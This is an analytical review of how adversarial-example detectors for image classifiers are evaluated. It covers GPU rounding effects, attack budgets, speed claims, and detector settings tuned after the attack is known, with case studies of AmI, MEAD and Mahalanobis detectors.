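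In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared matrix multiplication on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. An automatic search for the fastest routine chose the same one on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9. In a separate test of FP32 multiplication with Nvidia's standard library, none of seven cases gave identical results on all three GPUs. The largest differences were about 5 millionths of the output's scale.

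A paper that reports FP32 precision may have used something closer to FP16. Cooper and colleagues point out that, unless the user turns TF32 off, recent Nvidia GPUs typically carry out "FP32" multiplications in this format, which keeps only 10 binary digits of each input.

Batch size also affects how some detectors work. LID, for example, looks for an input's nearest neighbours within a batch. *GeoDetect* (2026), which applies LID to models that combine images and text, used 100 neighbours in batches of 128 for two models and 20 neighbours in batches of 32 for two others. A batch of 32 doesn't contain 100 neighbours, so someone who reduces the batch to fit a smaller GPU has to change the detector's settings, which can affect the score far more than rounding.

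### Which results can flip

Rounding changes a decision only if the score is very close to the threshold. Suppose a detector flags scores above 0.6, and moving to another GPU shifts each score by at most 0.00001. Only images that score between 0.59999 and 0.60001 can get a different decision. If 1% of images score within 0.01 of the threshold, evenly spread, then about 1 image in 100,000 falls in that range. A test on 10,000 images would most likely give exactly the same TPR and FPR.

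Suppose low precision shifts every score by 0.01, up or down at random. About 100 of the 10,000 images score within 0.01 of the threshold, and about 50 of them cross it. Some cross in each direction, so the share of flagged images changes by less than half a percentage point. AUROC should change even less, because it changes only when an adversarial image and an ordinary image swap places in the ranking.

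The classifier's own decision works the same way, but the margin, which is the gap between its two highest outputs, replaces the distance to the threshold. The margin is often small for adversarial examples. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, tends to end just past the boundary between two classes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, turn this into an inequality and build a detector on it. Suppose the classifier's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let q be the margin, x the original image and x′ a successful adversarial copy. Then

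q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The old class leads the new one by at least q(x) on the original image and trails it by at least q(x′) on the altered copy. The difference between the two classes' outputs must therefore change by at least q(x) + q(x′). That difference can change by at most √2 times the change in the whole output. If L is 1 and the attack changes the image by 0.1, the two margins add up to at most 0.14.

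For ordinary networks L is hard to calculate and often very large, so the inequality allows large margins too. Many attacks also go well past the boundary. PGD keeps raising the classifier's error for a set number of steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that rewards a larger lead for the wrong class. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets this confidence to 10, so the attack keeps increasing the lead until it reaches 10 units. Rounding is very unlikely to reverse a lead of that size.

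Near-ties can also affect which images a tester counts. If the tester keeps only successful attacks, an altered image that fools the classifier on one GPU but not on another enters the test set only on the first GPU.

Rounding probably matters more during the attack. Where the gradient is almost zero, rounding can reverse its sign, and a sign-based attack then moves the pixel a full step in the opposite direction. The next gradient is computed from a different image, so after 50 steps two machines may have produced noticeably different adversarial examples from the same photograph. The average score over thousands of images should still be similar, but reproducing the result image by image requires the saved adversarial images.

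### An experiment on graph networks

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, tested whether rounding alone can change a classifier's answers. They began with a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 terms and compares the total with a threshold. They placed an input exactly on the boundary and moved it away in steps of 10⁻¹². The answer stopped changing after 2,400 steps across all the orders of addition they simulated, and after 700 steps in 1,000 real runs on a GPU. Rounding therefore affected the answer only very close to the boundary, and the repeated GPU runs found only part of the region where it could.

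Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran their main experiment on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph. For the published table, they trained 100 copies of a ten-layer network on CORA, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, and tested on 500 nodes with an H100 GPU in FP32. The standard software adds the contributions of neighbouring nodes in whatever order they arrive, so two runs with the same settings and inputs can give different results. They compared this software with a version that fixes the order. They also searched for the most damaging order to get a worst-case bound, and tested the network while a deliberately chosen background workload on the same GPU disturbed the order.

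The table shows the average number of nodes classified correctly, out of 500, for some of the attacks.

| Attack and strength | Fixed order | Ordinary software | Worst-case order | Chosen background workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 402 | 403 |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.001 | 394 | 394 | 394 | 394 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 309 | 313 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 301 | 301 | 287 | 292 |
| Targeted, 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 298 | 303 |
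| Random noise, 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 383 | 389 |

Switching between the fixed order and the ordinary software left the average unchanged in every row, even though the ordinary software had 10,000 runs and a node counted as wrong if any run got it wrong. Losses appear only in the last two columns, which show the results of searching for a harmful order or workload.

According to the paper's summary, ignoring such effects can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. The results section gives this figure for the background workload and the targeted attack at 0.01, but the counts don't match it. A fall from 316 to 303 is a loss of 13 nodes, which is 2.6% of the 500 nodes or 4.1% of the original 316. The worst-case order loses 18 nodes, or 3.6% and 5.7% respectively. Thirteen is also the largest loss under the background workload in the full table, so the counts are safer to quote.

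The study did not test image classifiers or detectors. Graph networks are also unusually prone to variation between runs, because their main operation includes adding numbers in the order they arrive. Cooper and colleagues note that standard matrix multiplication usually gives the same result each time on the same GPU. For image detectors, the more relevant comparison is between different machines.

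### What language models show about different GPUs

Most of the recent measurements comparing results across machines come from language models. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve configurations, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in theory each model should have produced the same text in every configuration.

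One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation across the twelve configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The paper's summary describes the BF16 figure as "up to 9% variation", which could be mistaken for the full range. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Another reasoning model varied more on AIME in FP16 (6.0 points) than in BF16 (4.6), so higher precision did not always reduce the variation. Each standard deviation covers all twelve configurations, so it doesn't separate the effects of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size.

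Cooper and colleagues compared three models on single A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and test. Doing the calculations in FP32 reduced this to 0.51% or less. They then wrote routines that fix the order of addition for most of the calculation. The differences disappeared in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test, and one problem still differed in the twelfth. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused most of the disagreement.

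Cooper and colleagues also measured the gap between the two leading tokens. Moving between GPUs typically shifted it by 0.063 in BF16 and by 0.00002 to 0.00004 in FP32. The gap was below 0.1 for about 1% of tokens, and smaller gaps were proportionally rarer, so reducing the rounding error tenfold makes flips about ten times rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

These percentages don't carry over to image detectors. A language model generates thousands of tokens in a row, and one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 10,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one change. An image classifier makes one decision per image, so the same chance would affect about one image in a 10,000-image test.

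Other sources of variation are usually larger than hardware or software. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) developed a detector that looks for sudden changes between an image classifier's layers. They calibrated it many times on random sets of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points with 100 images per set, and 0.25 points with 2,500. A small calibration set can therefore cause a difference that a reader might wrongly blame on the machine.

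### When the inputs differ

Some apparent hardware effects come from differences in the inputs. Cooper and colleagues found that the software for one of their models, Llama 3.2, inserted the current date into every prompt, so runs that continued past midnight received different tokens from runs that had finished the day before. In tests that would otherwise have shown no differences between GPUs, this produced differences on up to 37.6% of problems. Using the same date in every prompt removed them.

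Image tests can go wrong in a similar way if two machines have different versions of the library that decodes or resizes photographs. Changes in image processing can have a large effect. With a threshold set for an FPR of 5%, the detector of Yun and colleagues flagged 6.5% of ordinary images after blurring and 78.8% after pixelation. Recalibrating on images processed the same way brought both figures back to about 5%. A resizing library would seldom change images as much as their pixelation did, but even a mild blur has a larger effect than a rounding error in the sixth digit.

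A tester can separate these causes by comparing the arrays of numbers that enter the classifier on each machine. If the arrays differ, the machines are loading or preparing the images differently. If they match, the tester can run the classifier on both machines and look for the first layer whose outputs differ. Results for the image detector AmI varied across operating systems and frameworks. Without these checks, a reader can't tell whether rounding caused such variation.

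### How strong an attack could the researchers afford?

An attack on a detector repeats the same calculation many times, and an adaptive attack has to run both the classifier and the detector at every step. If the defence involves randomness, the attacker also has to average over several runs at each step. Researchers with limited hardware often use fewer steps, runs or test images. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that simply cutting the number of steps makes attacks substantially less effective, and proposes a method that makes them more effective with the same amount of computing.

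Attacks can take considerable time to run. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that work on the parameters of a small network fitted to each image. On an RTX 2080 GPU, classifying one digit took 1.5 seconds and attacking it with 100 steps took 150 seconds. At that rate, attacking 1,000 digits one at a time would take about 42 hours. The full AutoAttack would take about 40 times as long as the paper's own set of attacks.

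*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) describes such a compromise. The tests included DiffPure, a defence meant to clean each image with a slow, random process before it reaches the model. The standard attack for random defences would have needed up to 4,000 passes through the model and back for each image (two attacks of 100 steps each, with 20 runs per step). This would have taken an estimated 25 hours on an H800 GPU or 38 hours on an A800. The researchers used 20 steps and 10 runs instead, which takes a tenth of the computing if they kept both attacks.

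*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes a similar compromise in testing a system whose detector decides which sound clips to clean. The adaptive attack had 20 steps with 8 runs each and covered 120 genuine and 120 fake clips. If a system makes 12 errors on 120 clips, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 6% to 17%, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. The test also omitted WavePurifier, a rival defence, because it was too slow to attack. Slow defences thus tend to face weaker attacks, which can make them look more robust than they are.

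For image detectors, tests by Yun and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter. They measured the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the classifier still classified correctly or the detector flagged. At a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, the share was 99.3% against PGD that ignored the detector. It fell to 33.7% against an adaptive attack that tries to fool both the classifier and the detector without setting one aim against the other. A third attack, which included the detector's score in its objective, reduced the share to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight it gave that score.

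Even 20.7% may be too high. It is the average of five runs with random starting points, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. An attacker who tried all five starting points on each image and kept whichever worked would do at least as well as the best single run. Yun and colleagues say that stronger optimisation and repeated starts remain to be tested. Their 50 steps of 0.002 could cover a distance of 0.1, about three times the budget, which was enough to reach the limit but may not have been enough to find the best image within it.

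They did not run AutoAttack against the earlier detectors in their ImageNet comparison because they had limited memory and computing resources. The new detector had a higher AUROC than six older ones against PGD (99.99% versus at most 98.4%), but this doesn't show that it would also lead against AutoAttack.

The CIFAR-10 results show why PGD is a poor substitute for AutoAttack. LNG, an earlier detector, had an AUROC of 91.4% against PGD and 84.0% against AutoAttack, even though its training included both attacks. Some of this drop may come from the perturbation budget, which was 0.02 for PGD and 8/255 (about 0.031) for AutoAttack. BEYOND, another earlier detector, scored about 99% against each attack.

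Readers could not learn any of this from the name of the GPU alone. They need the number of steps, starting points, runs per step and images, and the reason for reducing any of them. A plot of the attack's success against the number of steps would be even more useful. If success is still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early to measure the detector's robustness.

### What a speed claim means

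Zhang and colleagues report that their two detectors run 9 to 20 times faster on ImageNet than randomised smoothing, which they adapted into a detector. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Unlike many papers, theirs gives the GPU, an Nvidia V100, and the average time per image over 500 images.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster new detector | 0.020 s | 0.071 s | 0.190 s |
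| Slower new detector | 0.063 s | 0.151 s | 0.421 s |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.335 s | 0.437 s | 3.757 s |

The new detectors are 9 to 20 times faster than randomised smoothing on ImageNet, but only about 3 and 6 times faster on CIFAR-10. These ratios also depend on the settings for randomised smoothing, which used 512 noisy copies for its main estimate. Halving that number would cut its time by nearly half but make it less reliable. The timings don't include A²D, the strongest earlier detector in the ImageNet tests, so it's unclear whether the new detectors are faster than A²D.

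Absolute times determine whether a detector is fast enough for a particular use. Zhang and colleagues say that a driving system can allow tens of milliseconds per image, and content moderation hundreds. At 190 and 421 milliseconds on ImageNet, both detectors would be fast enough for moderation on a V100 but too slow for driving. A newer GPU might make them fast enough for driving, but the table doesn't show how much faster they would run.

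The speed ratio between two methods can also differ from one machine to another. Compared with an earlier method for making language models reproducible, Cooper and colleagues' routines were 1.17 to 1.43 times faster on the A100 and H100 but 1.6 to 3.1 times faster on the L40S. Their routines read half as much data from memory, which helps most on a GPU whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic.

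Reported times also measure different things. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports 0.0091 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, in batches of 64 and excluding image loading time. At that rate, a full batch takes about 0.58 seconds. A single image sent on its own could take anywhere from 0.0091 to 0.58 seconds, so the figure measures how many images the system can process per second rather than how long a user waits.

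*USAD* (2026) reports 0.772 seconds on ImageNet for a statistical test that compares 50 incoming images with 50 reference images. That is about 0.015 seconds per incoming image, similar to the CLIP-based detector's figure, but USAD gives one result for the whole group, so an operator would not know which images to reject.

Some researchers avoid hardware-dependent timings by counting arithmetic operations. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which studies attacks against language models, notes that this count doesn't depend on the GPU or the batch size, whereas those choices can change running time by orders of magnitude. Yun and colleagues report 0.49 billion operations for their detector on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 billion for BEYOND and 0.29 billion for LNG.

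Counts of multiplications and additions can be compared across papers, but they don't predict running time. Cooper and colleagues compared two methods that do essentially the same arithmetic, yet one took up to 3.1 times as long because it moved more data. Similarly, a detector that searches a large set of stored images may need little arithmetic and still be slow.

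## What happens when a detector's settings are chosen after the attack is known?

Most detectors have at least one setting that controls how many images they flag. Researchers who choose this setting separately for each attack, using that attack's images, can often reach whatever detection rate they want. This usually causes more false alarms, which a table of detection rates doesn't show. In deployment, an operator wouldn't know which setting to use without knowing which attack to expect.

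The best-documented case is AmI, a detector for face-recognition systems. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) reported that AmI flagged 94% of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack and 9.91% of ordinary images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran the released code with its default settings, and the detector flagged only 19% of the images from one of those attacks.

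### How AmI works

AmI assumes that a face classifier should recognise people by features humans can see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An adversarial example hardly changes those features, so the wrong answer must come from neurons that aren't tied to them. AmI strengthens the neurons tied to visible features, weakens the others, and checks whether the answer changes.

To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues replace the nose in a photograph with noses from other people and keep the neurons whose values change by more than the median for their layer. They then paste the original nose onto other faces and keep the neurons whose values change by no more than the median. A neuron that passes both tests is a "witness" for the nose. In VGG-Face, the network they tested, each feature has fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer, although the layers hold between 64 and 4,096 neurons.

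AmI then runs the image through a second copy of the network, in which a witness neuron with value v gets the new value

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witness values in the layer, and min is presumably the smallest of them. If any other neuron's value v exceeds the witnesses' mean μ, AmI shrinks it by multiplying it by e^(−(v − μ)/(100σ)). AmI flags the image if the two copies of the network assign it to different people.

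The parameter β sets how much AmI amplifies the witnesses. If a witness's value lies three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies it by 1.20 when β is 60, 1.46 when β is 8 and 1.60 when β is 5. The multiplier always stays between 1.15 and 2.15, but AmI applies it in successive layers, so the effects compound.

AmI has no numerical score or threshold, but β works much like a threshold. A smaller β makes the second copy differ more from the original network, so the two should disagree more often on both attacked and ordinary images. Detection rates at different values of β, like those at different thresholds, are therefore hard to compare unless the FPR is also reported.

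Tao and colleagues give a single value, 60, and say they chose it using 100 ordinary images that were not in the test set. This procedure is sound because it requires no knowledge of the attack.

A steady detection rate can hide a change in false alarms, as an experiment in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* shows. The experiment removed the witnesses for one feature at a time. Detection mostly fell by less than 5 points, and the paper concluded that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses. But the false positive rate rose from 9.91% to at least 18%, and to 27.41% without the nose, so AmI kept catching attacks partly because it flagged more inputs of every kind.

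### Five values of β for six attacks

Ma and Ye repeated six of the twelve published tests. These six tests use four attacks. Two of the attacks add a visible patch or pair of glasses to the photograph to steer the classifier towards a chosen identity, either the first on the classifier's list or the one after the correct identity. The other two attacks are the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which repeats it in small steps.

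The table shows the share of adversarial examples flagged. The last column gives the β with which Ma and Ye reproduced the full method's published result.

| Attack | Published, weakening only | Published, strengthening only | Published, full method | Replication, β = 60 | β that matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, next identity | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
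| Glasses, first identity | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next identity | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| Basic iterative | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

With β tuned for each attack, all six figures match the published ones to two decimal places. Ma and Ye conclude that the published accuracy came from adjusting β, and that Tao and colleagues did not disclose this.

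The exact match is weaker evidence than it looks. If the detection rate rises gradually from 0.19 to nearly 1 as β falls, some value of β will give 0.97. Anyone who can choose β separately for each attack could match six detection rates this way, whatever caused the original discrepancy.

The published results for the separate steps suggest another cause. Weakening does not involve β, and Tao and colleagues report that it alone caught 94% and 97% of the patch attacks. The replication used both steps and caught 19% and 40%, a gap that a different β in the original tests can't easily explain. The replication's six results also fall in the same order as the published results for strengthening alone, from the lowest for the patch aimed at the first identity to the highest for the fast gradient sign method. Perhaps weakening had much less effect in the replication because the code, the network's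 weights or the list of witnesses differed, and a small β made up for it.

AmI may also not need a different β for each attack. If detection keeps rising as β falls, a single value of 8 would match the published rates for both patch attacks and exceed those for the other four attacks. The six tuned values would be needed only to reproduce the published numbers exactly. How many ordinary images AmI flags at 8 matters more, but Ma and Ye do not report it.

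### An attacker who tries again

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019), whose abstract is the single word "No", had already given AmI a poor reputation when Ma and Ye examined it.

The original AmI paper did not specify how large a perturbation the detector was meant to withstand, so Carlini first had to find out. Tao and colleagues told him privately that the limit was 0.01 under L∞, which is about two and a half levels on the 0 to 255 scale and a third of what almost all other work allowed.

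To attack AmI, Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, altered the photograph until the original network was very confident in that identity, and checked whether AmI flagged the result. If it did, Carlini picked another identity and started again. This always worked eventually, after a median of 25 attempts. Carlini therefore gives AmI a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 9.9%.

A median of 25 attempts also implies that AmI flagged most of them. If every attempt has the same chance of getting through, half of all attackers succeed within 25 attempts when that chance is about 2.7%, so AmI would have flagged roughly 97% of individual attempts. Tao and colleagues report 97% and 100% for a similar attack under the L∞ norm. The two papers may therefore agree about what AmI does with a single image, but they describe different attackers. An attacker with only one attempt will usually fail, while one with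 a private copy of the detector can test images until one gets through and submit only that image.

Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence because the search for each altered image uses only the original network. The attacker still has to learn after each attempt whether AmI flagged the image. Carlini expected that an attack aimed directly at AmI would need far fewer attempts.

### The price of β = 5

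According to Ma and Ye, Carlini's code left β at its default of 60. To find out whether a different value would have stopped the attack, they used the same code to make 6,705 attacked images and compared β = 60 with β = 5. The test at β = 60 covers only 4,264 images.

| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled, image flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Classifier fooled, image not flagged | 3 | 0 |
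| Classifier not fooled, image flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Classifier not fooled, image not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |

Ma and Ye focus on the three images that fooled the classifier and escaped AmI at β = 60. AmI flags all three at β = 5, which Ma and Ye describe as a rise in the detection rate from 0% to 100%. The starting rate is 0% because they chose only images that AmI had missed. AmI flagged 10 of the 13 images (77%) that fooled the classifier at β = 60.

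The lower half of the table shows how the change affected images that had not fooled the classifier. At β = 5, AmI flagged 4,948 of 5,385 such images, or 92%. At β = 60, it flagged 10 of 4,251, or 0.2%. Ma and Ye do not calculate these rates, although their scheme labels such cases false positives. A detector that flagged images at random 92% of the time would have a 78% chance of catching all three missed images.

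These 5,385 images come from failed attacks, so they have been altered, and some operators would want them flagged. Measuring the true FPR at β = 5 would require ordinary photographs, which Ma and Ye did not test at that setting. The true FPR could be well below 92%. But the classifier still recognises the right person in these images, so there is little reason to expect AmI to flag unaltered ones at a very different rate.

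The two columns also can't describe the same images, because β has no effect on the original network, yet 13 images fooled it in the β = 60 test and 1,320 in the β = 5 test. Ma and Ye write that 4,264 of the 6,705 attacks "were carried out successfully" at β = 60, but they don't explain what success means when only 13 of them fooled the classifier. Perhaps the 4,264 are a subset of the 6,705. In that case, at most 437 of the subset's 4,251 failed attacks can have gone unflagged at β = 5, so AmI flagged about 90% or more of them, and the conclusion that a small β makes it flag far more failed attacks would hold. If the two sets are unrelated, that conclusion is less certain, although the choice of images could hardly explain a jump from 0.2% to 92%.

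AmI's behaviour at β = 60 is another sign that the replication was not running the same detector as Tao and colleagues. They reported false alarms on 9.91% of ordinary images, and on 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from a second collection, whereas the replication flagged only 0.2% of failed attacks. A detector that flags so few images would probably miss most patch attacks too. A fairer replication would lower β until AmI flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs, then report all six detection rates at that setting. If the rates came close to the published ones, the default of 60 would merely be wrong for this code, but if they stayed low, the published results would be in real doubt.

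Ma and Ye also criticise the original evaluation for testing only adversarial examples and so overlooking false positives, but Tao and colleagues did measure false positives on two collections. The criticism fits the replication's tuned results better, because they are reported without a false positive rate.

An earlier version of the work, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), concluded more favourably that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack with a different hyperparameter. Ma withdrew that version nine days after submitting it. The counts at β = 5 give its conclusion some support, since AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the classifier. If those were independent attempts, the chance of any one getting through is probably below 0.23%, and an attacker like Carlini would need a median of at least 300 attempts. But AmI may also reject most honest users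 at this setting, and neither version reports an attack designed for it. Ma and Ye chose β after seeing Carlini's attack, and a later attacker could choose a new attack after seeing β = 5, as Carlini did with the original detector.

### Windows, Linux and Mac

Ma and Ye also report that AmI's results depend on the operating system and on the deep-learning framework, the software library that runs the network. They give the outcome for individual images on three machines:

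| Machine and framework | Images that fooled the classifier | Flagged by AmI |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, PyTorch | 3 | 2 |
| Mac, PyTorch | 4 | 2 |
| Linux, Caffe | 4 | 0 |

With so few images, the differences could easily be due to chance. The largest gap is between Windows and Linux. AmI caught two of the seven images tested across the two machines, both on Windows. If it worked equally well on each machine, both catches would still fall on Windows one time in seven.

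The comparison also changes several things at once. Only one machine runs Caffe, and it is also the only one running Linux, so nobody can separate their effects. The Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy, as Ma and Ye point out, so the detector was protecting two different classifiers. The attacked images may also have differed, because the code picks a wrong identity at random for each attack. In two sets of Caffe results, the classifier mistakes person 202 for person 1674 in one and person 18 in the other.

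The Windows and Mac runs both used PyTorch, so they offer the cleanest comparison. AmI caught two of three adversarial examples on Windows and two of four on the Mac. It is worth checking why the photographs of persons 202 and 441 fooled the classifier on the Mac but not on Windows. The cause might be rounding, a different random target or a different way of loading the picture.

### One detector, many attacks

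The replication does not show how much of a detector's published score depends on knowing the attack, because so much else may have differed. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *MEAD* by keeping the classifier and the detectors fixed and changing only the attacks.

Three of Granese and colleagues' five detectors, LID, NSS and KD-BU, learn from attacked images. The other two are feature squeezing and MagNet. NSS detects disturbances in the statistical regularities of natural photographs, and KD-BU combines the density of similar training images with the classifier's uncertainty. Granese and colleagues trained LID, NSS and KD-BU on a single attack, PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03125, or about 8 pixel levels.

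They then attacked each test image in many ways, varying the method, the norm, the budget and the quantity that the attack is designed to increase. This quantity is usually the classifier's error on the correct class. Two alternatives, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance, push the class probabilities as far as possible from those of the original image. A fourth option, Gini impurity, makes the probabilities as even as possible, which leaves the image near the boundary between classes.

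Granese and colleagues group the attacks by norm and budget, and discard altered images that don't fool the classifier. A detector gets credit for an image only if it flags every remaining version in the group. This represents an attacker who can choose among standard attacks and, without needing to know anything about the detector, happens to pick one that it misses.

Averaged over the groups, the results on CIFAR-10 were poor:

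| Detector | Trained on attacked images | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | yes | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| Feature squeezing | no | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| MagNet | no | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| LID | yes | 64.0% | 81.8% |
| KD-BU | yes | 53.0% | 95.2% |

Training a detector on an attack gave no general advantage once the attacks varied. NSS did best and KD-BU worst, although both were trained on the same PGD images. On MNIST, however, MagNet did best, at 93.4%.

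The drop comes partly from the change of attack and partly from the rule that every version must be caught. The results for attacks under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, help separate the two effects. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Detector | Usual error | Kullback–Leibler | Fisher–Rao | Gini | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
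| KD-BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 50.9 |

Feature squeezing falls from about 93% to 75.4%, but it scored only 73.5% on the Gini attacks alone. Its weakness is the Gini attacks, and a test that left out Gini impurity would have missed it. The way the method computes its score suggests a reason. If an attack puts all the probability on one class and squeezing moves it all to another, the score is 2, the highest possible. If the attack splits the probability evenly between two classes and squeezing moves it all to one of them, the score is only 1.

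KD-BU scores about 70% or more on each kind of attack, so it has no single weak spot, but its score drops to 50.9% when it has to catch all four attacks on the same image. It evidently misses different attacks on different images, so an attacker who tries all four will often find one that works.

In the combined figures, a detector that gives every image a random score would have an AUROC of 20%, not the usual 50%. The strict rule counts an attacked image as higher than an ordinary one only if all four of its scores are higher, which happens one time in five when the scores are random. KD-BU's 50.9% is therefore better than guessing, though still useless in practice. The more attacks a group contains, the lower a guessing detector scores. Granese and colleagues note that the L∞ groups are hard partly for this reason, since several attack methods share each budget there.

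The strict rule can also raise a score slightly, as it did for feature squeezing (75.4%, against 73.5% for Gini alone). On some images the Gini attack fails, but another attack succeeds and the detector catches it easily. A test on Gini attacks alone discards those images, while the combined test counts them as successes for the detector.

The averages also depend on which budgets are included. The L∞ budgets run from about 8 levels to half the pixel range (0.5), and large changes are generally easier to detect. An average over budgets of 4 to 16 levels might have been different.

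Even on single attacks, the trained detectors did much worse than in the papers that introduced them. Granese and colleagues attribute this to their choice not to train a new detector for every attack. LID, for example, originally reached an AUROC of 98.94% on CIFAR-10 when trained on the attack it faced. When trained on PGD and tested on several L2 attacks with the usual objective, it averaged 73.7%. The networks and budgets also differed, so the change in training doesn't explain the whole 25-point drop.

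A small artificial experiment in the same paper isolates the effect. Granese and colleagues drew 600 points from two overlapping groups, trained a simple classifier to separate them, and attacked it using either the usual objective or Gini impurity. A detector trained on the usual attack was 71% accurate on that attack and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those and 63% accurate on the usual attack. Training on both gave 66.3% on the usual attack and 79.8% on Gini attacks. This was 5 to 7 points lower than training only on the attack that was used, but it avoided most of the loss from training on the wrong attack.

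### A threshold set on the wrong images

A detector can also look robust because of the ordinary images used to set its threshold. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found such a case in July 2026 and corrected it before drawing conclusions.

Borji studies an attack that changes an image so much that people can no longer recognise it, while the classifier still gives the original, correct answer. More typical attacks make a slight change that causes a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of the heavily changed images when the attack was not designed to evade it. Borji then designed an adaptive attack that also reduces the Mahalanobis distance, weighted by λ. At a λ of 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%, and the classifier still gave the original answer every time.

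One variant fits a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of one shared by all classes. Borji first set its threshold on the same images used to fit the covariances. With that threshold, the variant flagged 100% of the adaptive images at every λ, but its FPR on ordinary images it had not seen was 77%. With a threshold set on separate images, the FPR dropped to 4%, and the variant flagged none of the adaptive images when the test was repeated at a λ of 0.01.

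The mistake is easy to make because a covariance matches the images it was fitted on more closely than it matches new ones. Suppose the classifier produces 512 features and each class has 1,000 images. The way the covariance is computed makes the average squared distance of those images from their class mean about 512, whatever the data look like. For new images from the same source, with normally distributed features, the average is about 1,050. A threshold that looks strict on the images used for fitting will then flag nearly all the new ones.

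The problem is much smaller with a shared covariance. With ten classes, it is estimated from 10,000 images, and the average for new images is only about 540. This fits Borji's experience, where the separate covariances produced the misleading result. A calibration error can therefore favour one detector over another in the same table, even when the researcher treats them identically.

AmI at β = 5 and Borji's detector both caught every attack they were tested on, but they also flagged most of the harmless images checked. The cause for AmI was a setting chosen to catch the attack, and for Borji's detector it was a threshold that had not been tested on new images. Measuring the false positive rate on new, ordinary images reveals both problems.

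### When settings for a particular attack make sense

Researchers have some good reasons to fit a detector to each attack. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) describe this as general practice for detectors that learn from attacked images, which are usually trained and tested on examples from the same attack. The comparison platform DEEPSEC also set detectors' thresholds separately for each attack.

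Sometimes the defender knows the attack. A company may find that many people are using the same published tool against its service, or an investigator may have a batch of images that all came from one source. A detector trained on that tool's output is then a reasonable choice, and its score on new examples from the same tool is the relevant measure until the attackers change the tool or its settings.

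A score obtained with knowledge of the attack can also serve as an approximate upper bound on performance against unknown attacks. A detector that does badly even after training on the attack it faces is unlikely to do better against one it has never seen, so attack-specific tests can quickly rule out weak designs. The bound isn't strict, because training on a stronger version of the attack sometimes works better than training on the attack itself, as Metzen and colleagues found with faint changes to ImageNet pictures.

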